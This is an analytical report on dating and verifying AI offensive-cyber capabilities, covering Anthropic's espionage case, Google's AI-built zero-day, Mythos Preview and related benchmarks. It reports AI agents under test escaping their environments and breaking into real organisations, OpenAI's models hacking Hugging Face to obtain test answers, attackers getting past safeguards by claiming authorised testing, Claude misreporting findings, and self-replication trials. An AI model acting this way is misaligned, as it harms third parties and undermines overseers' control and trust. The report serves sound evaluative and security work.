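Many security specialists objected that they could not check any of this. A report on a break-in normally includes indicators of compromise, such as the internet addresses the attackers used and digital fingerprints of their files. Anthropic published no such indicators or log extracts, and did not name the hacking tools. Murray (2025) pointed out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that without the indicators, other organisations could not tell whether the same group had attacked them. Anthropic said the attackers relied mainly on standard open-source tools, which would have made file fingerprints less useful, but that does not explain why it left out addresses and dates.

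Others suspected Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of using dubious studies to frighten politicians into regulating open-source models out of existence. Meta published the weights of its own models, so LeCun also had an interest in the debate. An earlier episode, which The Stack recalled, deserves more weight than his accusation. In 2024 Anthropic's security chief claimed that its Opus model could find complex vulnerabilities with trivial prompting, but the researcher Sean Heelan then showed that, in the published example, the model appeared to have invented both the bug and the fix.

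The academics who spoke to the press mostly doubted that the operation was as autonomous as claimed. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity, found the 90% figure hard to accept because people had to check Claude's errors, and considered the operation closer to advanced automation. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, agreed that the attacks themselves were trivial but thought critics were missing what was new, that AI largely directed them. Both views appear in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*.

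#### The case for believing it

Several of Anthropic's admissions are hard to explain if it was inventing or exaggerating the campaign. It reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up passwords that didn't work, that most of the targets escaped, and that the attackers got past its safeguards simply by claiming to be doing authorised testing. A company might want people to know that spies favour its product, but it gains little by adding that the product gave them false information. The account is also technically plausible. Murray noted that many steps in a break-in resemble ordinary programming, which Claude Code already did well.

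Later public mentions of the campaign add little confirmation of Anthropic's report because they seem to rest on the same set of logs. On 26 November the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) asked Anthropic to testify to Congress, in a letter that cited Anthropic's report for the facts. The committee's press release described the operation as "AI-assisted" and "partially autonomous", which is milder than Anthropic's description. MITRE, a non-profit that maintains a catalogue of attack methods, added an entry that closely follows Anthropic's account and attributes the campaign to a group with a "likely" link to China.

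In September 2026 Anthropic reported that the same method had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state agencies to individuals, and that anyone could now download similar attack software. The report included indicators of compromise, which critics had found lacking in 2025. One of its cases, a Russian espionage operation that redirected hotel guests' internet traffic to deliver malware, matches a method that Microsoft had described in July. Microsoft's account corroborates the Russian operation, but it supports the earlier Chinese case only indirectly, by making it more likely that Anthropic's investigators can recognise a genuine campaign.

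The campaign very probably took place, and AI very probably did much of the work. The figure of 80% to 90% is much less certain, since only Anthropic can check it and it depends on what one counts. Whether the campaign was a first also depends on where one draws the line between AI helping with an attack and running it. In June 2025 Anthropic had already identified an operation in which someone used Claude during intrusions, but a person was still directing it closely. Anthropic noticed the later campaign in mid-September and the public learned of it two months after that, but the model must have been capable of such work at least since the campaign began.

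### Google's report of an AI-developed zero-day

On 11 May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group announced that it had, for the first time, identified attackers with a zero-day exploit that it believed they had developed with AI. Criminal groups had been planning to use the exploit against many targets at once. It was a Python script that bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems. The attacker still needed a valid password.

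Google told the tool's maker about the flaw and thought that finding it might have prevented the attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) added that the criminals' mistakes had probably interfered with their use of the exploit. It also called this the first "confirmed" case of its kind. Google said only that this was the first case its team had identified and that it believed AI was involved.

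Google's evidence was the script itself. It contained many explanatory notes like those in a programming course, detailed help menus and very tidy textbook formatting, all of which are common in code written by language models. It also included a severity score for the flaw. Flaws normally get such scores after somebody reports them, but this one was unknown, so Google concluded that a model had made up the score. Criminals seldom put tutorial-style notes in attack scripts, so it is easy to believe that a model wrote this one.

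Google said it had high confidence that AI had helped with both "the discovery and weaponization" of the flaw. The traces in the script don't support the claim about discovery. A skilled person could have found the flaw by reading the source code and then asked a chatbot to write a neat script to exploit it. That script would have the same notes, menus and invented score as one from a model that had found the flaw by itself.

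The type of flaw also makes it more likely that AI found it. The tool's developer had written an exception that contradicted the tool's own security rule. Conventional scanning software looks for crashes and mishandled data, so it tends to miss such contradictions, whereas a language model can detect that code does not do what its developer intended. But people were finding such mistakes by reading code long before language models existed. Google presented the script's features as examples, so it may have had stronger evidence that it did not publish. On the published evidence, AI almost certainly wrote the script and may well have found the flaw.

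Google also did not name the model, saying only that it did not believe the criminals had used Gemini. Google can search Gemini's logs but not its competitors', and nobody else can search the logs of a model that criminals run themselves. Without the model's name, readers cannot look up its release date or tell how long criminals had been able to do this. For example, if the criminals used a model whose weights were made public in 2025, the ability had been available to anyone for months.

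Anthropic had already announced in April 2026 that Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days, so Google's May report was not the first sign that AI could do this. The report does show that criminals had begun to use such abilities by then, and possibly earlier.

### The drones in Libya

Disputes over whether a machine acted by itself are older than language models. In March 2021, a United Nations panel of experts on Libya reported that drones had pursued forces retreating from Tripoli in 2020. The weapons it named included the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone. The panel called such weapons lethal autonomous systems and said their users had programmed them to attack without a data connection to an operator. About two months later, news outlets around the world reported that a drone might have attacked people autonomously for the first time.

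The panel described what the weapons could do and stated that they had been in the battle, but it did not say that a Kargu-2 was choosing its own targets when it attacked, or that one had killed anybody. The manufacturer's chief executive denied that the drone attacked people without an operator's decision. Wreckage and photographs can identify a drone, but they don't show which mode it was in at the time. To settle the question, investigators would have needed the drone's internal records or an honest account from its operators.

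The definition of "first" was also in doubt. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that searches for radar stations and dives into them without further instructions, dates from the 1990s. So the Libyan case could be a first only for autonomous attacks on people, and nobody had established that one had occurred there.

### How companies dated the incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several organisations discovered that AI agents under test had broken into real computer systems. Nobody had told the agents to attack those particular victims, so these were not cases of criminals using AI. They are still relevant because investigators began with the same kinds of evidence as in criminal cases, and because the dates kept changing.

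Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. It reported detecting an intruder earlier that week who had moved through its internal systems over a weekend. It concluded from more than 17,000 recorded events that an autonomous AI system had run the whole attack. It did not know which model the system used, and considered both a commercial model with its safeguards defeated and an unrestricted model with public weights.

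The intruder was a group of OpenAI's models taking a test. OpenAI (2026) explained on 21 July that it had been measuring their hacking ability, with their tendency to refuse reduced, in an environment without direct internet access. The models found and exploited a zero-day in the software that supplied the environment with program packages. They then reached a machine with an internet connection, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test answers, and broke in to get them. Hugging Face had therefore been right about the AI from its own records alone, but its description of an "attacker" was wrong in much the same way as the popular reading of PromptLock.

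In its first account, OpenAI said its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. It traced the activity inside its own network on 19 July. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and only then realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI did find the activity on its own network, but Hugging Face had detected the break-in about a week before OpenAI understood its own part in it.

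OpenAI also gave an earlier start date in a technical report on 26 August. CyberScoop reported that, according to OpenAI, the behaviour behind the breach had emerged in its research environment more than two months before the incident, which means early May or before. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published an outside analysis the same day. However, OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so the only source for the earlier date is OpenAI itself.

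OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents, among 141,006 test runs, in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. The earliest dated from April. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything.

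Anthropic's search had also missed some records. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, the company found another set of tests with internet access. These included a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems in January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious (Anthropic, 2026).

| Incident | When it happened | How it came to light |
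|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January 2026 | Anthropic found it in August, in records its first search had missed |
| Three other Claude models break into three organisations | April 2026 onwards | Anthropic found them on 23 and 24 July, after OpenAI's disclosure |
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | July 2026 | Hugging Face detected it that week, and OpenAI recognised its part on 20 July |
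| Agents under test at AISI act against real people and organisations | July 2026 | AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July |

AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. Scientific American reported that Meta, too, had disclosed a case in which a testing error gave a model internet access and the model exploited a weakness at another company.

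The earliest known incidents occurred in January, but a chart of these incidents by disclosure date would show none before July and then a sudden rise. Much of that apparent rise happened because people started looking for such incidents.

OpenAI described the Hugging Face breach as the first known case of an "automated agent collective" acting offensively without authorisation. That claim depends on the word "collective", because Anthropic's January incident was an earlier unauthorised break-in by a single agent. There is no indication that the January incident required anything as difficult as OpenAI's zero-day.

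### First seen means first caught

Detection bias is the error that arises because people can report only the cases they notice. Suppose investigators catch each use of a new capability with probability *q*, independently of the others. The first case they catch is then the true first case with probability only *q*, and on average it comes after

1/*q* − 1

earlier cases that nobody noticed. If investigators catch one case in ten, they will on average have missed nine before the first they report.

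The effect on the date depends on how fast use is spreading. If the total number of cases doubles every three months, the tenth comes about ten months after the first (log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 doublings). If it doubles every month, the delay is a little over three months. Nobody knows the value of *q* for criminal attacks. It was clearly low for the victims of Anthropic's misconfigured tests, even though those agents did not try to hide.

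Investigators are also more likely to catch some cases than others. Clumsy attackers leave more traces than careful ones, and the script Google found might have attracted less suspicion if the attackers had deleted its explanatory notes. A criminal who sends thousands of requests to a commercial model is easier to notice than one who runs a model on their own computer. The first case to become public is therefore likely to involve conspicuous activity on a closely monitored service.

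Each provider can also see only how its own models are used. Anthropic acknowledged that its view of the 2025 campaign was limited to Claude, but suggested that attackers were probably using other companies' models in similar ways. A security researcher known as the Grugq asked why Chinese state hackers would need an American company's model if China was doing so well in AI. Claude may have been better at the job. But Anthropic would not have seen a group that ran a Chinese model on the group's own computers, so it could not tell from its logs which models Chinese hackers preferred, or whether another group had done the same thing earlier. A company that publishes many reports of misuse may have more misuse, better monitoring or a greater willingness to publish.

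A thorough search of existing records can reduce the bias. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts found all four known incidents again and no others of similar severity, which makes January a much better-supported starting date for its own tests than April was. But a search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about one time in twenty, and investigators who already know about the four may design a search suited to finding them. The search also covered only Anthropic's tests and training, so it could not find attacks by customers or incidents at other companies.

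The reported date is too late when cases are missed and too early when false cases are counted, as it would have been if PromptLock had been listed as a crime. Security firms that search harder for AI-written malware will find real attacks sooner, but they will also find more student projects, research prototypes and ordinary scripts that a criminal tidied up with a chatbot. To tell the real attacks from the rest, they need to know who wrote a program and whether anyone used it, which they can seldom learn from the program alone.

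## Demonstrations by developers and researchers

Unlike attackers, developers and researchers publish their first successes. They know which model they used, what they asked it to do and when it worked. One genuine success proves that the task is possible for that model, but it doesn't show how often the model succeeds, how much people helped, or whether an older model could have done the same. Developers and researchers also choose what to demonstrate and what to leave out, and they seldom publish their failures in full.

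### Three claims from 2024

In April 2024 Fang, Bindu and colleagues at the University of Illinois reported in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* that GPT-4 had exploited 13 of 15 publicly known software flaws. Every other model they tried, including GPT-3.5, failed on all 15. GPT-4 had the official description of each flaw, and without the descriptions it succeeded only once. The security researcher Chris Rohlf objected that exploits for many of the flaws were already online and that GPT-4 could search the web, so it might have copied them. This was hard to check because the team had not published its prompts. A year later, some of the same researchers released CVE-Bench, a set of 40 critical flaws in web applications, and the best agents exploited at most 13% of them. The two results are compatible because the CVE-Bench flaws were harder, and the difference shows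 how much a success rate can depend on which flaws researchers choose.

In November 2024 Google announced that Big Sleep, the successor to Project Naptime, had found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Google believed this was the first public example of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory error in widely used software. Those qualifications were necessary because other AI systems had already found flaws. Another team's system had found a different SQLite bug that could only crash the program in August, and in October Protect AI had announced previously unknown flaws found by its own AI tool, but they were not memory errors. Google's researchers had also shown the agent recent changes to the code and asked it to look for related mistakes. They thought a conventional testing tool built for SQLite would probably have done at least as well. The claim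 was accurate as worded, and Big Sleep went on to find more flaws, including 20 that Google announced in August 2025.

That December, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University published *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. Two models with public weights had made working copies of themselves, Meta's in 5 of 10 trials and Alibaba's in 9. The models' files were already on the computer, so the task was mostly to copy them and start a program. A model that escaped human control would also have to get its weights out of a protected system, obtain computers and money, and keep the copy running. RepliBench, which AISI published in April 2025, tests such steps separately. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of 20 groups of tasks when allowed ten attempts at each task, but on only 9 of 20 in their hardest versions. Models could rent cloud computers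 but had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. AISI concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating themselves, although they were improving quickly. The Fudan trials show that models could copy themselves under easy conditions by December 2024, which is a much weaker finding than the paper's title suggests.

### Anthropic's claim about Mythos Preview

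Anthropic's announcement of 7 April 2026 was much better documented than any of these. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) claimed that the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to.

An attacker needs to find a flaw in software and then exploit it by building an attack that uses the flaw, for example to take control of the machine. A model can be much better at one of these skills than at the other. Anthropic claimed a large improvement in both, but its own comparison with the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, suggests that most of the improvement was in exploitation.

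| Anthropic's test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes of the two mildest grades in open-source programs | About 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Complete takeovers in the same test | 0 | 10 |
| Working exploits for flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine | 2 | 181 |

The first two rows come from a test in which each model ran once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, and Anthropic graded the worst crash from each run. Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many minor crashes as Opus 4.6, and these depend mostly on finding mistakes. Mythos Preview also took complete control of ten programs, in about 0.14% of its runs, while Opus 4.6 took control of none. The third row comes from a test using flaws that Opus 4.6 had found itself but had turned into exploits only twice in several hundred attempts.

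Carlini and colleagues described a few cases in detail. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw that let a remote attacker crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The run that found it cost less than $50, but it was one of a thousand runs that cost almost $20,000 in total, and the team pointed out that nobody could have known in advance which one would succeed. With no help after the initial request, the model also found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a related operating system, and wrote an exploit that gave an outsider complete control of a server. The exploit was easier to write than most because several standard protections happened not to apply to that part of the code.

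The team also reported that after several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the model had found flaws that an attacker could reach over a network but had not managed to exploit any of them remotely. It could exploit Linux only from an account already on the machine. Anthropic's researchers worked with the model to make some of the browser attacks more serious, so not every step of those attacks was "fully autonomous".

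Outsiders could check very little of this in April, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed and Anthropic was withholding the details. For some flaws, Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from its unpublished reports. When it releases a report, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the same document existed on 7 April. This is a good way to prove a date without helping attackers, but readers can't judge whether a flaw is real or serious until they see the report.

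### What Opus 4.6 could do with an expert's help

FreeBSD's developers published a warning about the 17-year-old flaw on 26 March, twelve days before Anthropic's announcement, and credited Carlini "using Claude". Three days later the security company Calif gave the warning to Claude and asked for an exploit. Calif's *MAD Bugs* (2026) reports that Claude produced a working one about eight hours later, after roughly four hours of actual work. Carlini and colleagues mention what appears to be the same work and identify the model as Opus 4.6.

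Calif said this was, to its knowledge, the first remote kernel exploit "both discovered and exploited by an AI". The claim, which appeared about a week before Anthropic's, is easy to misread. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview found the flaw, so the "AI" in Calif's sentence was two different models. A person had also sent 44 messages to Claude. Many were trivial, such as requests for a clearer write-up, but in others the person rejected approaches that could not work remotely, told the model which stage to solve first, and pointed it to an earlier exploit to learn from.

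Calif's *The Taking of FreeBSD One Two Three* reports that in March the company used a single request to start an audit of FreeBSD by Opus 4.6 and more than 25 copies of a smaller Claude model. The audit produced 39 confirmed findings, and three of them became working exploits that each gave complete control of a machine over the network. FreeBSD's developers added a warning to the manual instead of redesigning the affected feature, which they intended only for private links between trusted machines. Calif published the exploits months later, so dating the capability by that publication would place it well after Mythos Preview.

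This is consistent with Anthropic's statement that Opus 4.6 almost never developed exploits on its own. By the end of March, an expert using a model already on sale could attack an operating system's kernel. The advance in April was therefore that Mythos Preview could do this without an expert, and far more often.

### Cheap models and the FreeBSD flaw

The best-known challenge to Anthropic concerned finding software flaws and came from AISLE, a company whose AI system finds and repairs them. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort described how he cut the faulty function out of FreeBSD's code, told eight cheap models what the function did and where its input came from, and asked them to assess its security. All eight spotted the flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. Only one of the eight fully explained the OpenBSD flaw, which was much harder.

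Fort, AISLE's chief scientist, concluded that the system built around a model matters more than the model. AISLE sells such a system, so it benefits if customers believe this, just as Anthropic benefits if they believe its model is exceptional. The security writer Bruce Schneier, who apparently advises AISLE, went further in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), calling it "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models.

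Fort's test could not establish that, because he had already picked out the right few lines from the FreeBSD kernel's roughly 35,000 files. He acknowledged not showing that cheap models could find and exploit the flaw from start to finish. When he asked the models how someone might exploit it, their answers were often sensible, but none built and ran an attack.

The test also could not show whether the models would raise false alarms, because the code was faulty. Two days after Anthropic's announcement, Fort added a follow-up because a reader had found that one of the models still reported a flaw in the repaired code. He ran six models three times on each version. They flagged the faulty version in all 18 runs, but also flagged the repaired version in 12 of 18.

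That error rate would make a large search impractical. Suppose one function in 1,000 has a serious flaw, and a model flags every faulty function and two-thirds of the sound ones. Someone would have to check about 666 false alarms for each real flaw (999 × 2/3). The false alarm rate on ordinary code is probably lower, because the repaired function closely resembles the faulty one. One model, GPT-OSS-120b, was right every time, but that included only three answers on repaired code. A model with a 63% false alarm rate would still get all three right about 5% of the time (0.37^3 ≈ 0.05).

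In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning software, reported a test without such hints. Its researchers gave five models, including Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the whole file containing each flaw and asked them to find a vulnerability. Each model had eight runs per file. Semgrep concluded that none had correctly found either flaw.

This is accurate under Semgrep's strict scoring, but the detailed FreeBSD results are more mixed. GPT-5.4 identified the right function and described part of the problem in two of its eight runs. Opus 4.6 reached the right function in seven of eight, each time after first blaming something else. When Semgrep supplied only the faulty function, both models described part of the problem in all eight runs, so they did not need the "extremely revealing hints" that Semgrep's summary mentions. The OpenBSD result was clearer, as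 none of the 40 runs on the whole file produced a complete answer.

Semgrep did not run the same test on Mythos Preview, so we don't know whether it would have succeeded under those conditions. Eight failures are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to 31%. Anthropic had made a thousand runs on OpenBSD, although it spread them over many files. An older model might also have found the flaw with that many runs.

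Fort answered with a better experiment, described in *System Over Model*. His simple scanner gives a cheap model every file in turn, asks it to look for common kinds of memory error, and then has it review its findings. Six models read the entire 1,653-line FreeBSD file, three times each. They found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in the repaired file only once. GPT-5.4 succeeded in all three of its runs, although it had given only partial answers in two of eight runs under Semgrep's simple prompt. The model and the file were the same, so most of the difference probably came from the supporting software, the prompts and the scoring. However, Fort designed the scanner after Anthropic had published the flaw, so he knew what it needed to find.

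He then ran the scanner on the whole FreeBSD kernel with one of OpenAI's cheapest models, which produced hundreds of candidates. AISLE reviewed the 30 to 40 most promising more closely and reported several bugs, including a 26-year-old memory error whose severity FreeBSD's developers were still assessing. All of AISLE's experiments that weekend cost less than $100 in model use, not counting the reviewers' time. This is good evidence that finding flaws like those in FreeBSD did not require Mythos Preview. Fort did not claim to have rediscovered the OpenBSD flaw, so it is still unknown whether an older model could have found it unaided.

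### Epoch AI's cyber index

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of them tests of exploitation, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The trend therefore implied that such a model would appear in about November 2026, with a range of July 2026 to May 2027. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

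Epoch also explains why many people had thought Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equal. Some comparisons, including AISI's first result on The Last Ones, used the early snapshot of Mythos Preview instead of the stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners in April. The early snapshot was close to GPT-5.5. Other comparisons relied on benchmarks that were nearly saturated.

Newer benchmarks left models more room to improve. *ExploitGym* (2026) contains 898 real flaws, and a model must turn each one into a working attack within two hours. With standard defences switched off, Mythos Preview solved 157 and GPT-5.5 solved 120. The benchmark's makers told Epoch that only about 60% to 70% of the flaws can be turned into a working attack. If the true figure is 65%, the two models solved about 27% and 21% of the solvable flaws. Switching the defences on reduced success substantially, though not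 to zero.

Epoch's evidence was not fully independent of Anthropic. Much of the jump came from four sources: ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's cyber ranges, and a test of attacks on financial contracts. Anthropic helped create the financial contracts test and worked with the makers of ExploitGym and ExploitBench to measure its model. AISI's ranges are the most independent of the four, and when AISI tested the April version on them, it also had a clear lead over earlier models.

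Anthropic also reported a success rate from another test, which is easier to interpret than a few impressive examples. Mythos Preview started from 18 recent Firefox security patches, which attackers can study to find the flaws they fix, and built working attacks for 8 of the 18 on its own. With so few patches, the true success rate on similar ones could be anywhere from about 22% to 69%.

### Flaws found in real software

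Epoch found no unsaturated benchmark for detecting flaws in source code, so it counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 well-known organisations. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The rise coincided with Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving selected partners access to the model.

Spending on the search rose too. Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in free use of its models, and OpenAI was funding a similar programme. If spending at these organisations had tripled, a 3.6-fold rise in flaws found would need only a 20% improvement in the number found per dollar. The count therefore can't show how much of the increase came from a better model.

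Mozilla's work on Firefox allows a more direct comparison with an older model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that trials of Mythos Preview led Mozilla to fix 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times the number it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. The search with Opus 4.6 came first and presumably found some of the easier flaws, which makes the later result more impressive. But Mozilla may have searched much harder the second time.

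Other comparisons differ on how large the improvement was. The Decoder reported that the security company XBOW found Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, or 55% fewer when it could read the source code. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) ranked Mythos 15th of 17 for the share of known flaws it found. Mythos detected only 20 of 144 flaws of one type, in which a user can open somebody else's records by changing an identifier. However, Semgrep could run Mythos only inside Anthropic's security product, which looks for many types of flaw, and it scored the results by a different method. Another model's score in the same study varied 6.5-fold between three sets of supporting software. The low ranking is therefore weak evidence about the model itself, but it is a good reason not to assume that a model that excels at finding memory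 errors will find every other kind of flaw.

#### The curl scan

Sceptics most often cited curl, a data-transfer tool installed on billions of devices. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a scan of curl by someone with access to Mythos. The resulting report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg, who leads the curl project, and his colleagues accepted one, of low severity. They judged three to be false positives and the last an ordinary bug. He saw no evidence that Mythos found more advanced problems than earlier AI tools, and thought the publicity was mainly marketing.

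Those earlier tools had already led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl over eight to ten months, so most of the easier mistakes were gone before Mythos Preview searched the code. This made curl a poor test for comparing models, much like a saturated benchmark. Stenberg made a similar point and added that Mythos might be much better on other software.

SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026) reports that a later curl release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, four of medium severity, after a community effort that followed the Mythos scan. AISLE's system had found several of them, including one that had been in the code for 25 years. Mythos Preview had therefore missed flaws that other tools and people could find, although one scan is a small effort compared with weeks of work by many researchers.

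#### Thousands of reported flaws

In April Anthropic said it had found thousands of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities. By late May, outside security firms and Anthropic's own staff had assessed 1,752 that the model rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real but confirmed the severity of 62.4%, so the model's severity ratings were often too high.

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for the public findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severely. This weakens Epoch's view in June that better judgement of severity was one of Mythos Preview's main advantages, though Anthropic's list also includes findings by other Claude models.

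The newest count is Garrity's November update for his employer, VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic had listed 37,966 findings, made 7,349 of them public, and marked 217 as fixed. Of the public findings, 28% were either duplicates (1,654) or withdrawn by Anthropic (419).

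A low number of fixes doesn't mean the reported flaws aren't real. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that, as of October, Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates and blamed a shortage of human reviewers. Maintainers also need time to write repairs. But unreviewed candidates are weak evidence of capability, and a headline that counts them as discoveries overstates what anyone has confirmed. By November, curl's maintainers had assessed 25 of 34 published reports. They concluded that 19 were not vulnerabilities and rated the other six low severity.

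Garrity found that developers had already repaired 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. Someone had therefore discovered those without Anthropic's help, though not necessarily by using an older AI model.

### Which part of the claim held

Anthropic's claim about exploitation has held up well. Mythos Preview did far better than Opus 4.6 with the same number of runs, and later benchmarks and AISI's tests also support the claim. The claim about finding flaws is only partly established. Mythos Preview was very good at finding them, but earlier models were already good at it, and nobody has published a comparison that gives old and new models the same budget on the same unfamiliar code. Epoch reached much the same conclusion in June, and later evidence has not settled the question.

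The two skills therefore need different dates. AI systems could find serious unknown flaws in well-tested software long before April 2026, as Big Sleep and AISLE's work in 2025 shows. An expert could get a working kernel exploit from Opus 4.6 by 29 March 2026. A model could find and exploit such flaws without help by 7 April at the latest, when Anthropic announced the FreeBSD case. The true date is probably somewhat earlier, since Anthropic's staff had been using a version of Mythos Preview since February.

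## What developers publish and what they hold back

Most public evidence about the strongest AI models comes from the companies that build them. They run many more tests than outsiders can, and they decide which results to publish, when, and in how much detail. Even if every published result is accurate, readers can get the wrong impression because they never see the rest. How much readers learn from a disclosure depends on what the company would have published if the facts had been different. They learn very little from "our most powerful model yet" if the company would have announced that anyway.

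### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to hold back

Critics who think developers exaggerate point out that warning about a model's dangers also advertises its power. Such warnings bring press coverage and may impress investors, who matter more now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public. The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* called the share sale a record debut. Frightening claims may also persuade governments to pass rules that hurt competitors, as LeCun alleged over the espionage report. The critics' best argument is that a company can exaggerate with little risk of being caught, because outsiders can't test a model it hasn't released.

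Companies also have reasons to say less than they know. Deciding that a model has reached a capability threshold can delay its release, and admitting a problem can create legal trouble. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own safety framework, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. This gives companies a reason to promise little and to be slow to decide that they have reached a threshold. They also want to keep their research from competitors.

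The strongest reason to withhold details is that some would help attackers. In April 2026, Anthropic had this reason for not describing unpatched software flaws. But it is a much better reason to withhold an attack method than to withhold dates, success rates or the number of attempts, which a company can usually publish without helping anyone break in.

A disclosure deserves more trust when the company gives something up to make it, though the sacrifice can be smaller than it looks. After OpenAI found preliminary evidence on 7 August 2026 that Astra might have Critical cyber capability, it moved work on the model into more secure systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week. But researchers used 17.2% more on other models, offsetting about 85% of the loss. These figures imply that the total fell by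 only about 2%. The security measures were real, but they barely reduced the amount of training and experimentation, so they are weaker evidence of sacrifice than the 59.2% drop suggests.

### The staged release of GPT-2

The argument over whether developers exaggerate danger goes back at least to February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text in many styles. OpenAI released a small version but withheld the full model, because people might use it "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". According to a review of that year by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, people in AI policy mostly approved, but many machine-learning researchers thought OpenAI was deliberately creating hype and objected that they could not replicate or verify its work.

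OpenAI released a medium version of GPT-2 in May, a large one in August and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the intervals gave OpenAI time to analyse risks and benefits as model size increased. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI wanted to learn from the smaller models first because larger ones tend to write more coherently. In August OpenAI said that malicious use of the large version, or a discovery by one of its research partners, could still change its plan to release the full model.

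When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had already shown that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, but this showed only that such misuse was possible.

People found text from the full version of GPT-2 only slightly more credible than text from the large version, which was already public. When researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the text's credibility on a ten-point scale, the medium version scored 6.07, the large version 6.72 and the full version 6.91. By withholding the full version from August to November, OpenAI held back an improvement of 0.19 points. Several outsiders had replicated GPT-2 in whole or in part by then, and others had released larger language models.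 One independent researcher, Conor Leahy, said he had copied the model and would publish it in defiance of OpenAI, but he changed his mind after talking to the company and other researchers.

Judgements of the episode still depend on whether one assesses the model or how it was released. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, praised the gradual release but told MIT Technology Review that he questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in effect that the field needed practice before the stakes were high. CSET thought the discussion was a step in the right direction, even if this model was not especially risky.

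With hindsight, Etzioni and Clark were each partly right. OpenAI's worry about GPT-2 itself looks exaggerated, since OpenAI saw little sign of harm in nine months of monitoring and much better text generators are now in everyday use. The staged release was a more lasting idea, and Anthropic did something similar in 2026 when it gave Mythos Preview to selected partners first. But the case of GPT-2 doesn't prove that every later warning is hype. OpenAI had warned of possible misuse but had not measured how much harm people could do with the model, whereas Anthropic based its warning about Mythos Preview on measurements, and AISI's tests supported much of it.

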